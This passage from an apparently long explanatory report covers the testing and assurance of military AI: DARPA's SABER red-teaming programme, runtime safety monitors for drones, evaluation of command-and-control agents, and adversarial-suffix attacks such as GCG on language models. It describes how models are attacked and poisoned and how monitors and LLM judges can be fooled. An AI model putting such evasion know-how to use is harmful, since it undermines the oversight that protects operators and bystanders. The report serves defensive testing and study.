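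Here p is the average of the two rates, 0.85, and d is the difference between them, 0.10, so n is about 200. If the testers changed one factor at a time, they would need 200 questions under normal conditions and another 200 for each of the five factors, or 1,200 in all. In a designed experiment, they would ask about 400 questions, half at each level of every factor, and balance the other factors within each half. Every question would then count towards all five comparisons.

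Five factors with two levels each make 32 combinations, but the testers can run only 16 of them, with 25 questions each. If they choose the right 16, they can still separate the effect of each factor and the joint effect of each pair. This works only if joint effects of three or more factors are negligible.

Pairs of factors matter a great deal when an opponent is at work. For example, the system might answer 90 percent of questions correctly in normal conditions, 86 percent with a false report in the files and 84 percent over a degraded link. If the two effects added up, it would still answer 80 percent correctly with both. But over a degraded link the system may retrieve only one report instead of the usual five, and that report may be false. Accuracy could then fall to 55 percent, and testers who changed one factor at a time would miss the drop.

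O'Brien adds two requirements that most published tests of language models ignore. The trials must be independent, so earlier questions left in the model's working memory must not influence its next answer. They must also be interchangeable, meaning that the questions within one test condition are equally hard. Otherwise testers will report a misleading margin of error. She also recommends writing new questions, because the public ones may be in the model's training data.

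Scoring is simple when a question has one right answer. For summaries and judgements, O'Brien prefers a jury of experts. Many companies use a second language model as the judge, which is faster but adds the judge's errors to the result. Suppose the judge passes 95 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. A system that is right 90 percent of the time then scores 87.5 percent, and one that is right 60 percent of the time scores 65 percent, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 22.5. Testers can correct for this by having experts score a sample of the same answers to measure how often the judge is wrong.

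The testers should also repeat some questions word for word, and follow others with "Are you sure?". Variation in the wording of an answer does little harm, but it is much worse if the model drops a right answer because someone questioned it.

After the experiment, which used the same false report every time, the red team attacks the system by reading its answers, rewriting the report and trying again. The red team's success rate belongs in a separate column from the experiment's averages because the red team is looking for the worst case.

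Finally, the testers repeat the work in an operational setting, with soldiers who have a deadline and a unit that plays the opponent. This requires developers and operators to work side by side. *Air Force, Space Force Advance AI Battle Management Integration in MASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-week experiment in Las Vegas where they did so, and where airmen and Space Force personnel assessed AI tools meant to speed up their decisions. When the vendor updates the model, the testers can run the same design again and compare the results. O'Brien admits that the first round takes a large investment, but later rounds cost less, which matters if the Pentagon wants new models within 30 days of release.

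### SABER and its four kinds of attack

Through its SABER programme, which Bastian manages, DARPA is trying to make the red team's part of such a campaign realistic. Its solicitation of the same title (2025) explains why laboratory results are a poor guide. Researchers who attack AI models usually control the input completely and have the model's parameters. In the field, attackers can't control the glare or the weather, and they have to steal the parameters. DARPA therefore treats published success rates as an upper bound and says nobody knows how close an opponent could come to it. *SABER*, the official summary of the programme, calls the operational security risks of battlefield AI "largely unknown".

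Bastian's hypothesis is that a red team can assess such systems more effectively if it combines four kinds of method, which he abbreviates to PACE:

- Physical methods change what the sensors see, for instance with camouflage, decoys or printed patches.
- Adversarial AI methods calculate inputs that make the model fail.
- Cyber methods break into the computers that store the data or the model.
- Electronic warfare methods interfere with sensors and data feeds by transmitting energy.

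An "AI kill chain" is a sequence of steps that uses one or more of these methods against the AI. For example, the red team might steal a copy of a drone's model and use it to design a better patch. Bastian says no earlier work had combined all four.

In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he complained that testing had been "overly focused on the model". His diagram marks eight points of attack, including the terrain in front of the sensors, the database, the training process and the finished model. In one of DARPA's examples, an opponent who gets into the training data could make a model fail in one environment while it still performs well on test ranges. A good result from an operational test at one of those ranges would then be worth very little.

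SABER's red team has to do its damage through the AI. It may alter a model's parameters so that a vehicle steers badly, or use a jammer to corrupt sensor data. It may not take over the steering directly, and ordinary attacks on the opposing team's command posts don't count.

The programme has two exercises, each with its own vehicle:

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive across terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
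| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras and thermal |
| Measure of performance | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned location | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |
| Months of the programme | 5 to 13 | 14 to 22 |

DARPA hasn't named the ground vehicle. In DARPA's *SABER Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), a bidder assumes that it comes from RACER, an earlier DARPA programme on fast off-road driving, and DARPA doesn't correct this in its answer. The drone's developers are adding AI so that the drone can finish its mission after jamming has cut off the operator, and the red team's job is to attack that AI. This comes close to testing the combination of jamming and patches, which separate tests would miss.

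The first four months of the programme are for preparation and the last two are for writing up. Each exercise consists of four experiments of about a week, in its first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first experiment, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. In the other three, it adds tools that contractors have built for SABER. The experiments also vary how much the red team knows about its target, from full access to the model to no access.

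DARPA measures progress with a score for the red team's effectiveness:

ARTE = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without attack. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The weights a, b and c add up to 1. DARPA wants the score to rise by 10 percent over the baseline in the third month, 20 percent in the sixth and 40 percent in the ninth.

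For example, suppose the red team's attacks slow the ground vehicle from 10 metres a second to 6, so that P is 0.6. Suppose also that T and C are both 0.8, and the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The denominator is then 0.7 and the score is 1.43. To reach the final target of 2.0, the red team has to reduce the denominator to 0.5. It can do that either by slowing the vehicle to 2 metres a second with time and cost unchanged, or by halving the time and cost with the vehicle still moving at 6 metres a second. A commander would want to know which of these had happened, and the score alone doesn't show it.

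Bastian proposes the inverse of the score as a rough measure of operational security risk. This inverse falls as the attacks improve, so a lower value means a higher risk.

SABER can test its hypothesis about red teams only roughly. The same red team attacks the same vehicle for nine months, so a better score at the end may come as much from familiarity with the vehicle as from new tools. Bastian also hopes that attack methods that work on both the vehicle and the drone will apply to new systems, since the two differ so much in viewpoint, lighting, sensors and movement. But if an attack stops the vehicle and fails against the drone, nobody will know which difference was responsible, because they all changed at once. O'Brien's designed experiments are meant to avoid this problem.

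For large models, SABER's main limitation is that it excludes them. The programme covers discriminative AI, which classifies what the sensors detect. DARPA told bidders to expect a "small" model of this kind on the drone and no generative foundation models. A system like Fury, in which language models write orders for vehicles, would be outside its scope. Bastian's reason is that industry already red-teams language models and has neglected the older kinds of machine learning that weapons use. This division of work is sensible, but a company that tests its chatbot for harmful answers learns little about how well a brigade could use it under jamming.

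SABER is also running late. DARPA planned to start in November 2025 but signed its first contracts in February 2026. One of them, worth $3.9 million, went to BAE Systems, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). In May Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks. If the schedule runs from February, the ground exercise began in June 2026 and will end in February 2027, and the drone exercise will end in November 2027. DARPA doesn't appear to have published any results. It may never publish much, because participants need secret clearances and DARPA must approve whatever they write.

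### Eight hundred findings about medical chatbots

The Pentagon has released figures from one exercise with large language models. Its Chief Digital and AI Office ran it with the non-profit Humane Intelligence and announced the outcome in January 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*, more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered to test three well-known models. Using fictional patients, they had the models summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. The organisers hid which model was which to prevent bias. The volunteers reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, including some related to patients' demographics.

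That is about four findings per volunteer. The total measures how many problems this group noticed and reported in the time it had, and it would have grown with more people, more hours or a looser definition of a problem. It can't be converted to a failure rate because the Pentagon didn't say how many conversations the volunteers held. They found a problem in one conversation out of ten if they held 8,000, but in one out of a hundred if they held 80,000. An invented drug dose also counts the same as a tactless phrase in the total. And the findings can't be used to rank the three models unless the volunteers spent equal effort on each.

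Nor does the total show how many problems the volunteers missed, although the organisers could have estimated that from the overlap between testers. Ecologists count fish this way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. If one team finds 100 distinct faults and a second team finds 80, of which 40 are the same, the estimated total is

100 × 80 / 40 = 200

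The teams have found 140 faults between them, so about 60 remain. The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice some are harder, so both teams tend to find the easy ones and the true total is usually higher than estimated. Even so, a hospital commander would learn more from such an estimate than from the figure of 800.

The Chief Digital and AI Office planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for future products and to write a playbook for other parts of the department. Every model answers the same questions on a benchmark, which provides the missing denominator for calculating failure rates, but the benchmark is useful only until a vendor trains a model on it.

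### Testing every new model automatically

The Pentagon can't assemble two hundred clinicians every time one of its eight vendors releases a model. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, invited proposals for a system that could test each new model on release. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence is a partner in the project. The request, which Peck describes in Military Times, is for a test harness, which is software that feeds tasks to a model, records what it does and scores the results the same way each time. The harness must work with any contractor's model and favour none.

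It must also simulate "operational stress and network degradation in a controlled, reproducible environment". Simulation lets testers subject every model to the same interruption at the same moment, such as a 20-second outage halfway through planning a strike. They could also delay or break up the model's messages. A jammer's crew, though, would choose the worst moment for the particular unit it was jamming.

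Automated red teaming can try thousands of hostile prompts and known attack patterns overnight, so it is well suited to checking whether an update has reopened an old weakness. It will miss attacks that nobody has thought of unless it can also invent new ones.

The Defense Innovation Unit also wants to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. The Army's separate scores for analysts and for Maven don't show how well an analyst does with Maven's help. The analyst might catch most of Maven's errors and do better than without it, or trust it too much and do worse.

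Earlier research suggests that such a harness will be much easier to build for some models than for others. In *Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Test Harness*, Freeman, Adams and colleagues (2024) designed a framework for the Pentagon's operational testing office and tried it on two kinds of model. One kind classifies radio signals. The researchers found it fairly straightforward to build a harness for these models, and they released software that generates artificial signals for training and testing. Each artificial signal comes with the correct label because the software generates it as a specific type.

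For the other kind, language models, Freeman and colleagues concluded that testers need more research on datasets, metrics and how to balance results from tasks with competing goals. For instance, a model that refuses dangerous requests more often may also refuse legitimate ones more often, and a harness needs a rule for weighing the two. They recommend that the Pentagon keep private test sets for each task, because developers will probably use all public data for training. They also admit that their framework doesn't separate a language model from the larger system around it. In the brigade's case, this would make it hard to tell whether a wrong answer about the bridge came from the model or from the search that supplied its documents.

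Official guidance in Britain and India covers principles and responsibilities more than experimental design. The British Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, requires each part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and teams to manage risks throughout a system's life. India's *Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) Framework* (2024) sets out five principles: reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy. An officer judging a model's robustness under either document will still need evidence from experiments and red teams.

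### The faults that nobody found

Khlaaf and Myers West could welcome all these tests and still object that a red team finds faults without showing how many are left. They want to know whether a system's risk stays below a limit, and even a long list of faults doesn't establish that.

The objection is strongest for general-purpose models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues warn that a model with many uses creates "an extremely large test universe". O'Brien concedes that even a simple question-answering system soon has more factors than anyone can test, and tells evaluators to set priorities. Twenty factors with two levels each make more than a million combinations. Evaluators who use designed experiments can test far fewer, because they assume that the joint effects of many factors are negligible. This is usually reasonable for weather, terrain and tired users, which aren't chosen to make the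 system fail. But an opponent will look for the rare combination that the assumption rules out, and a hidden backdoor is one such combination.

Testers have a good answer to part of this objection. A red team attacks the system after the experiment because testers don't rely on the experiment to find such combinations. They also don't promise that no faults remain. O'Brien aims to give decision-makers results with a known margin of error and to tell them the limits of the test. Similarly, when a bidder asked DARPA about tools that would provably work against any AI-enabled physical system, the agency replied that such guarantees "may be less important than the operational effectiveness". Armed forces have long bought aircraft on this sort of evidence, since nobody can fly a new design in every possible condition.

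They also answer that testing has to be continuous. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) says its exercises will be "more than just one-off verifications" and that SABER, if it succeeds, would ultimately ensure that soldiers can trust the AI to complete their mission. SABER can't do that by itself, because making the vehicles more robust is outside the programme's scope. DARPA will share what it learns with the vehicles' developers, but someone else has to repair the faults and test again.

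In March 2025 DARPA named the Pentagon's operational testing office first among the organisations it hoped would take over SABER's methods. Two months later Hegseth made cuts to that office. The testers' case depends on skilled people running repeated campaigns, so for now a shortage of those people may be a bigger obstacle than any flaw in the method.

Even a well-staffed red team can offer only limited assurance. It might report that ten specialists with a stolen copy of the model, three months and $500,000 could not slow the vehicle by more than a fifth. That result would help a commander, who can judge whether the enemy is likely to have more time, money or skill, but it would not cover a different vehicle, an updated model or an attack the specialists didn't think of.

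## The view that only narrow claims can be supported

Some safety engineers and test specialists think armed forces should ask only for claims no broader than the test evidence supports. In their view, nobody can show that a drone steered by a large model is safe. But engineers may be able to show that it will not leave a marked area, because they can enforce that limit with a small program they fully understand.

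Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that testing alone is not enough for a critical system. Engineers also have to know how the system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that matter. Nobody knows these things about a large model. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they conclude that engineers should stop pursuing "safe AI" and aim for "safe use of AI", which means treating the model as an untrusted black box and checking its outputs from outside.

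### An assurance case for one drone

An assurance case consists of a claim about a system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument that connects the two. The safety case that Khlaaf and Myers West ask for is an assurance case about safety. Suppose a drone stayed inside its area on 200 test flights. This evidence supports a claim about combat only if someone can argue that the test flights resembled combat. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats this resemblance as a separate claim that needs support.

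A claim about one use in one environment can still be very broad. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) uses the same top claim for every AI system: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Supporting that claim for a strike drone would require evidence that its model will recognise trucks, ignore decoys and resist any pattern an opponent might paint, throughout the drone's service life.

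A narrow claim requires much less. Suppose a drone with rotors carries a large model that reads orders and proposes routes. Its owners want to keep it inside a rectangle of 5 by 8 kilometres, because a village lies beyond the northern edge. They claim that the drone will not leave the rectangle, whatever route the model proposes, as long as the motors work and the wind stays below 12 metres a second. A separate program, the monitor, enforces the limit. The assurance case then rests on four supporting claims:

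| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every command to the motors passes through the monitor | Inspection of the wiring and code; attempts to bypass the monitor | A maintenance port that also accepts commands |
| The monitor knows the drone's position to within 10 metres | Test flights tracked by instruments on the ground | A false navigation signal |
| The monitor takes over early enough | A calculation of the stopping distance, checked in flight | A heavier load than in the tests |
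| The drone then brakes and stays where it is | Flights in the strongest permitted wind | Ice on the rotors |

If all four conditions hold, no proposal from the model can take the drone past the edge. None of the four conditions concerns the model's accuracy, so a vendor could supply a new model every month, as Hegseth wants, and the case would remain valid as long as the monitor, the sensors and the airframe stayed the same. However, the case gives no assurance that the drone will find the right truck.

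*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top claim name the versions of the system and the model, the operating conditions, who has authority over the system and how much risk is acceptable. The case should also list the changes that would require new evidence, which for this drone would include a heavier camera.

### How the monitor limits the model

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the most common design, the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that nobody has verified with a monitor, a switch and a simple backup controller. In the drone, they would work like this:

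1. The model proposes a command, such as flying north at 20 metres a second.
2. The monitor reads the drone's position and speed from the sensors.
3. It calculates where the drone would stop if it followed the command until the next check and then braked.
4. If that point is inside the rectangle, the switch passes the command to the motors.
5. If the point is outside, the switch blocks the command and the backup controller makes the drone brake and hover.

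The cycle repeats several times a second. The monitor accepts a command only if

d > v × t + v² / (2a) + e

Here d is the measured distance to the edge, v is the highest speed towards the edge that the drone could reach before the brakes take effect, t is the delay until they take effect, a is the braking deceleration, and e is the largest error in the measured position. With a speed of 20 metres a second, a delay of half a second, a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared and an error of 10 metres, the drone needs 10 + 50 + 10 = 70 metres. At half the speed it needs 27.5 metres, so the model can still fly it close to the edge at low speed.

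This is enough because the drone starts with room to stop, and the monitor accepts a command only if there will still be room to stop at the next check. The drone therefore always has room to stop, whatever the model proposes. Engineers need to prove this only for the monitor and the backup controller, which is far easier than proving it for a model with billions of parameters.

A more refined monitor changes unsafe commands instead of taking over completely. If the model orders the drone to fly north-east near the northern edge, this kind of monitor reduces the northward part of the command and lets the drone continue east. Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, studied how a neural-network flight controller with such a filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria. They write that traditional verification would take hundreds of billions of hours of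 testing. Without a filter, the examiners' reasoning has the form

C and V, therefore P

where C stands for the properties they have verified in the controller, V for those of the vehicle, and P for the safety property they want. With a filter it becomes

C′ and R and V′, therefore P

R stands for the verified properties of the filter, while C′ and V′ are simpler requirements than C and V. Rowanhill and colleagues found two criteria that a complex neural network could hardly meet by the usual methods, and wrote arguments based on the filter for both. One criterion requires engineers to show that software doesn't contribute to hazards. The filter only partly satisfies this criterion, because it prevents only the hazards that its limits describe. The argument is for an abstract design, so applying it to a real aircraft would still require evidence about that aircraft.

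The backup controller need not be simple either. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) check the backup's plan during operation as well, so nobody has to verify the backup in advance. In their case study, neural networks controlling groups of modelled F-16 fighters occasionally gave unsafe commands, but the architecture prevented collisions.

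### Results from real aircraft

Airliners have used a related design for decades. According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 has a complex main controller and a simpler secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The secondary controller keeps the aircraft within limits that engineers already understood.

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a military example with published results. Here the unverified controller is a human pilot, who may black out in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up. The software predicts the path of an escape manoeuvre and compares it with the terrain. If the aircraft will soon be too close to the ground to escape and the pilot has not reacted, the software pulls it up. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* divides automatic collision avoidance into similar steps: predict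 the escape paths and the threat, decide whether to evade, evade, and notify the pilot.

In testing that ended in 2010, the Air Force recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s carried the software. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 13 pilots and 12 aircraft.

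SOFREP, a military news site, describes one of these rescues. A student pilot's F-16 was diving through 10,800 feet at 613 knots while the instructor called for the student to recover. Less than two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, the software pulled the aircraft up.

This record shows that a monitor can protect an aircraft without information about why its controller failed. It doesn't show how often the software fails in service, because a count of rescues leaves out any crashes the software should have prevented. The ground is also a hazard that is easy to describe and involves no deliberate deception.

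Engineers have since added monitors to systems that use learned software. The Air Force has tested AI in dogfights with the X-62A, a modified F-16, and its safety work builds on the F-16's collision avoidance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In a DARPA-funded demonstration, engineers simulated a defect in a learned component that taxis an aircraft. A monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe, according to the project site Assured Autonomy. Ancel (2024) describes NASA flights of small drones with a risk monitor that runs independently of the autopilot. When the risk becomes too high, the system or a pilot can start an emergency procedure.

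Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) gives the reason for this approach. Engineers cannot trace a learned component's code back to a requirement, so they cannot rule out unexpected behavior and can only design the rest of the system to keep it from doing harm. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies the design to controllers that use foundation models for perception and planning, but it is a research agenda and cannot yet add to the flight record.

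### Agents in command and control

Many military uses of large models don't involve steering anything. In June 2026 the Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools, and often a memory, to pursue a goal over many steps, and that chooses its own sources. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

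Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods could support such a promise. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and extracted 240 distinct test practices. They then worked out what each practice takes for granted about the system under test, and interviewed about a dozen specialists to put the findings in context. The result was a list of eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken:

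| Ordinary tests assume that | Agents weaken this because |
|---|---|
| Behaviour falls into classes, so one example can stand for many | They put together new actions as they work |
| Testers know the inputs in advance | They choose their own sources |
| The connected tools and databases stay the same | They can gain new ones in service |
| Repeated trials are independent samples of a stable process | Each step depends on earlier steps |
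| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Their memory changes without an update |
| The objective stays fixed | They reorder priorities as the situation changes |
| Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | They exchange free text that no specification covers |
| A human supervisor can understand the system and intervene in time | They act fast, change and delegate work |

Richard and colleagues illustrate the assumption about classes with an agent that proposes two transfers of units. One moves a maintenance unit between support areas, and the other takes away the unit that screens the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. Testers using an ordinary method would put both transfers in the class "unit reassignment" and try one example, so the agent would pass if they chose the maintenance unit.

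Some experimental evidence also goes against the assumption about parts and wholes. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker combined two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 percent of the time. Together, the models produced unsafe outputs 43 percent of the time. The experimenters combined the models to cause harm, so a military staff system wouldn't necessarily behave that way. But the result shows that testing two models separately can miss what they do together.

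From the first seven assumptions, Richard and colleagues derive ten narrower claims. They match each one with methods that could support it:

| Narrow claim | Methods that could support it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role and setting | Scenarios sampled from declared conditions, as for self-driving cars | Combat is harder to describe in advance than roads and weather |
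| Testers can recognise a bad plan behind an acceptable answer | Scoring of each step; rules about the order of actions | Labelling the steps is expensive |
| Software checks high-consequence actions before they happen | Formal rules; policies verified before use | Mission goals in ordinary language are too vague |
| Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from normal variation | Repeated runs; monitoring in service | A good average can hide instability |
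| Testers can find the cause of a change and judge whether it was justified | Logs; replay; altered memory contents | Logs show what was involved, which may not be the cause |
| Corrections reach every part of the system in time | Tracing of dependent records | Damage can spread before the correction does |
| Testers have evidence about the assembled team of agents | Designed tests of team structures; red-teaming of the whole team | Red-teaming of whole teams is immature |
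| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages; structured handovers | Handover standards are still emerging |
| Testers can trace a failure and follow its spread | Planted faults; independent checks at handovers | Checks miss well-formed messages with wrong content |
| Testers can detect behaviour that arises only in the team | Measures of stability during tests and in service | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

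The claim about checking actions in advance is most like the drone's rectangle. A checker screens the model's text before it becomes an action, such as sending an order to a unit, and blocks anything that breaks a rule. If engineers verify the rules before deployment, each check during use is only a quick comparison.

A bad plan is much harder to recognise. Testers can have a second model judge each step, but no judge did well on all types of task in one benchmark that Richard and colleagues cite. When researchers in another study rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, the judges' false-positive rate rose by up to 90 percent. An opponent who can influence what an agent writes might therefore get a bad plan approved. Richard and colleagues recommend using such judges to explore and sort results, not to certify a system.

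The largest omission concerns the eighth assumption, human supervision. Richard and colleagues explain why agents make it harder to rely on, but they leave the remedies to research with human subjects. They also note that officers approve more recommendations both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes a habit. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show that anyone is supervising. The omission is serious because armed forces usually promise human oversight alongside testing.

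The study covers only public documents, so classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems. It also leaves out older machine learning, such as a drone's truck detector, and language models that answer single questions without keeping context. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, and ran no tests of their own. Many of their proposed methods come from preprints that nobody has tried in command and control. They also do not decide how much risk is acceptable, which Khlaaf and Myers West would settle first.

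### When the monitor is wrong, and when the limits are not enough

A monitor acts on what its sensors report. Suppose a false navigation signal makes the drone appear 100 metres south of its true position. When the monitor measures 70 metres to the northern edge and takes over, the drone is already 30 metres beyond it. After another 60 metres of delay and braking, the drone stops 90 metres outside the rectangle, even though the program has no fault. Engineers can add a second source of position, such as sensors that measure the drone's acceleration, and have the monitor trigger the fallback when the two sources disagree.

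But a fallback that is safe in peacetime may be unsafe in war. A drone that brakes and hovers in view of enemy troops still satisfies the claim about the rectangle, but the troops will probably shoot it down. An opponent who knows about the monitor may try to trigger it. The choice between hovering, landing and flying home is therefore partly tactical.

The sensor problem is worse if the monitor has to recognise something. A rule against striking when a bystander is near the truck requires a monitor that can detect bystanders, which in practice means another learned model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and recommend that it differ from the main model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. The benefit depends on how different they are. Suppose each model misses 2 percent of bystanders. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bystander 0.04 percent of the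 time. If instead all the misses occur in smoke, which is present 5 percent of the time, each model must miss 40 percent of bystanders there to miss 2 percent overall. Even if their errors within smoke are independent, both then miss the same bystander 0.8 percent of the time (0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4), or 20 times as often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against combining evidence without considering such common causes.

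People can also defeat a monitor. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines a test aircraft on which the safety pilot and engineer can switch off the monitor or change its settings. That is sensible in a flight test, where a pilot is ready to take control. But on a fielded drone, an intruder who could change the coordinates of the rectangle wouldn't need to attack the model.

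Writing the limits down is the next difficulty. Engineers can define a rectangle, a maximum speed, or a rule that no strike order leaves the system without the commander's approval code. No comparable rule captures "strike only lawful targets" or "carry out the commander's intent". Supporters of narrow claims reply that substitutes can help. A list of protected buildings and a ban on strikes near them would prevent some unlawful attacks, but the list would not cover a family travelling in an ordinary truck.

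A harmful recommendation can therefore satisfy every limit. The model may pick the wrong truck inside the permitted area, at a permitted time and far from any protected building. If the commander misses the error and enters the approval code, every check passes. The agent that removes the screening unit before an attack poses the same problem, because it may be fully authorized to propose transfers.

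The assurance case never covered this harm, and the commander should know that. A force could let the model propose routes, which engineers can check, but not targets until there is separate evidence for that task. This would exclude some of the uses the Pentagon wants most. A narrow case for a model that proposes targets is still possible, but it would have to include measured error rates and evidence of how well people catch the errors.

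Bloomfield and Rushby recommend several different layers of protection, so that no single failure causes an accident. For systems that consist mostly of a language model, they admit that the outside checks will probably need more AI. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) also calls monitoring in service a necessary layer, but says it can't replace other evidence. It finds that most work on monitors covers local safeguards and doesn't connect them to the system's requirements and tests.

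That gap matters because a commander has to accept or refuse the whole drone, including the parts nobody could assure. Richard and colleagues propose assigning each remaining uncertainty to a named owner and setting conditions under which the evidence expires. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) adds that assurance cases traditionally assume a fairly stable system, so someone also has to keep the case current as the model changes. Named owners and expiry conditions establish who must stop using the system when its evidence no longer applies, but they don't make the system less likely to select a wrong target.

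## Whether larger models are harder to break or only harder to check

A commander would need fewer checks around a drone's model if the model were very hard to fool. Hegseth expects commercial models to keep getting more robust, and developers have improved them partly by making them larger. Khlaaf and Myers West expect a general-purpose model to have more ways to fail. Both views could be right, because a large model could be harder to break and also harder to check. A model is harder to break if an opponent needs more resources to make it fail, and harder to check if a tester has to do more work to support the same claim about it.

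### Why checking takes more work

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a prompt has 100 of them, or about 75 English words. Since 50,000 is about 10 to the power 4.7, the number of possible prompts is

50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

A tester who ran a million prompts a second for a century would get through about 3 × 10¹⁵. Nearly all possible prompts are nonsense, but an opponent can use those too.

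This number depends on the vocabulary and the length of the prompt, not on the number of parameters. The smallest model in a family may accept the same prompts as the largest. Even the toy truck detector, with its 10,000 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible images. Its worst case was easy to find because the detector is one long sum. A model with billions of parameters and many non-linear steps has no such shortcut, and mathematical proof still takes a great deal of computation at that size. Testers therefore have to try a sample of inputs and hope that the model behaves similarly on the rest.

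Larger models need larger test samples mainly because people give more capable models more to do. A truck detector has one task and takes its images from a few kinds of camera. A general-purpose model at a headquarters might have 20 tasks, five kinds of user and ten sources of data, which makes 1,000 combinations. At 200 questions per combination, a full test needs 200,000 questions. Connecting an eleventh source adds 100 combinations and 20,000 questions. A designed experiment can greatly reduce these numbers, at the risk of missing a rare combination.

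Each question also takes more computing on a larger model. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so the same test takes ten times as much computing on a model with 100 billion parameters as on one with 10 billion. An attacker who searches for weaknesses by running the model faces the same increase. A larger model can therefore easily seem harder to break when it only takes more computing to run.

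### What size does for language models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested whether size protects a language model by attacking two families of models. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. They suit this test well because their developers trained them all on the same set of about 300 billion tokens, and they differ in little except size. The Qwen2.5 models are newer and ranged from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

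Most of the tests asked a model to sort text into one of two classes. It had to decide, for example, whether an email was spam, whether a film review was positive, or which of two words was longer. A headquarters might use a model in much the same way to separate urgent reports from routine ones. The attacks added a short string of tokens to the end of the text:

| Attack | Tokens added | How it finds them |
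|---|---|---|
| RandomToken | 10 | Draws tokens at random until a set works or the budget runs out |
| GCG | 10 | Uses the model's parameters to pick promising replacements, step by step |
| BEAST | 25 | Adds one token at a time and keeps the most damaging candidates |

There are about 10⁴⁷ ways to choose ten tokens. In the main comparison, GCG examined at most 1,280 candidates, 128 in each of up to ten steps. The number of possible inputs is a serious problem for a tester who wants to rule out failure, but it hardly slows an attacker, who needs only one failure and can use the model's own parameters to find it.

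Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model misclassified a text that it had classified correctly before the tokens were added. On film reviews, size seemed to help a lot. GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20 percent of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one with 124 million. On the comparison of word lengths, size made no visible difference. For Qwen2.5, size helped somewhat on film reviews but not on spam. Parameter count alone did not predict whether a given model would resist the attack on a given task.

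In one further test, Qwen2.5 models had to refuse harmful requests, and their robustness rose steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because these models, unlike the classifiers, had received safety training, and because larger models learn more from each example of it.

They found much more regular patterns when they varied the attacker's computing. The odds of success, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate, roughly followed a power law:

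odds = c × Kᵃ

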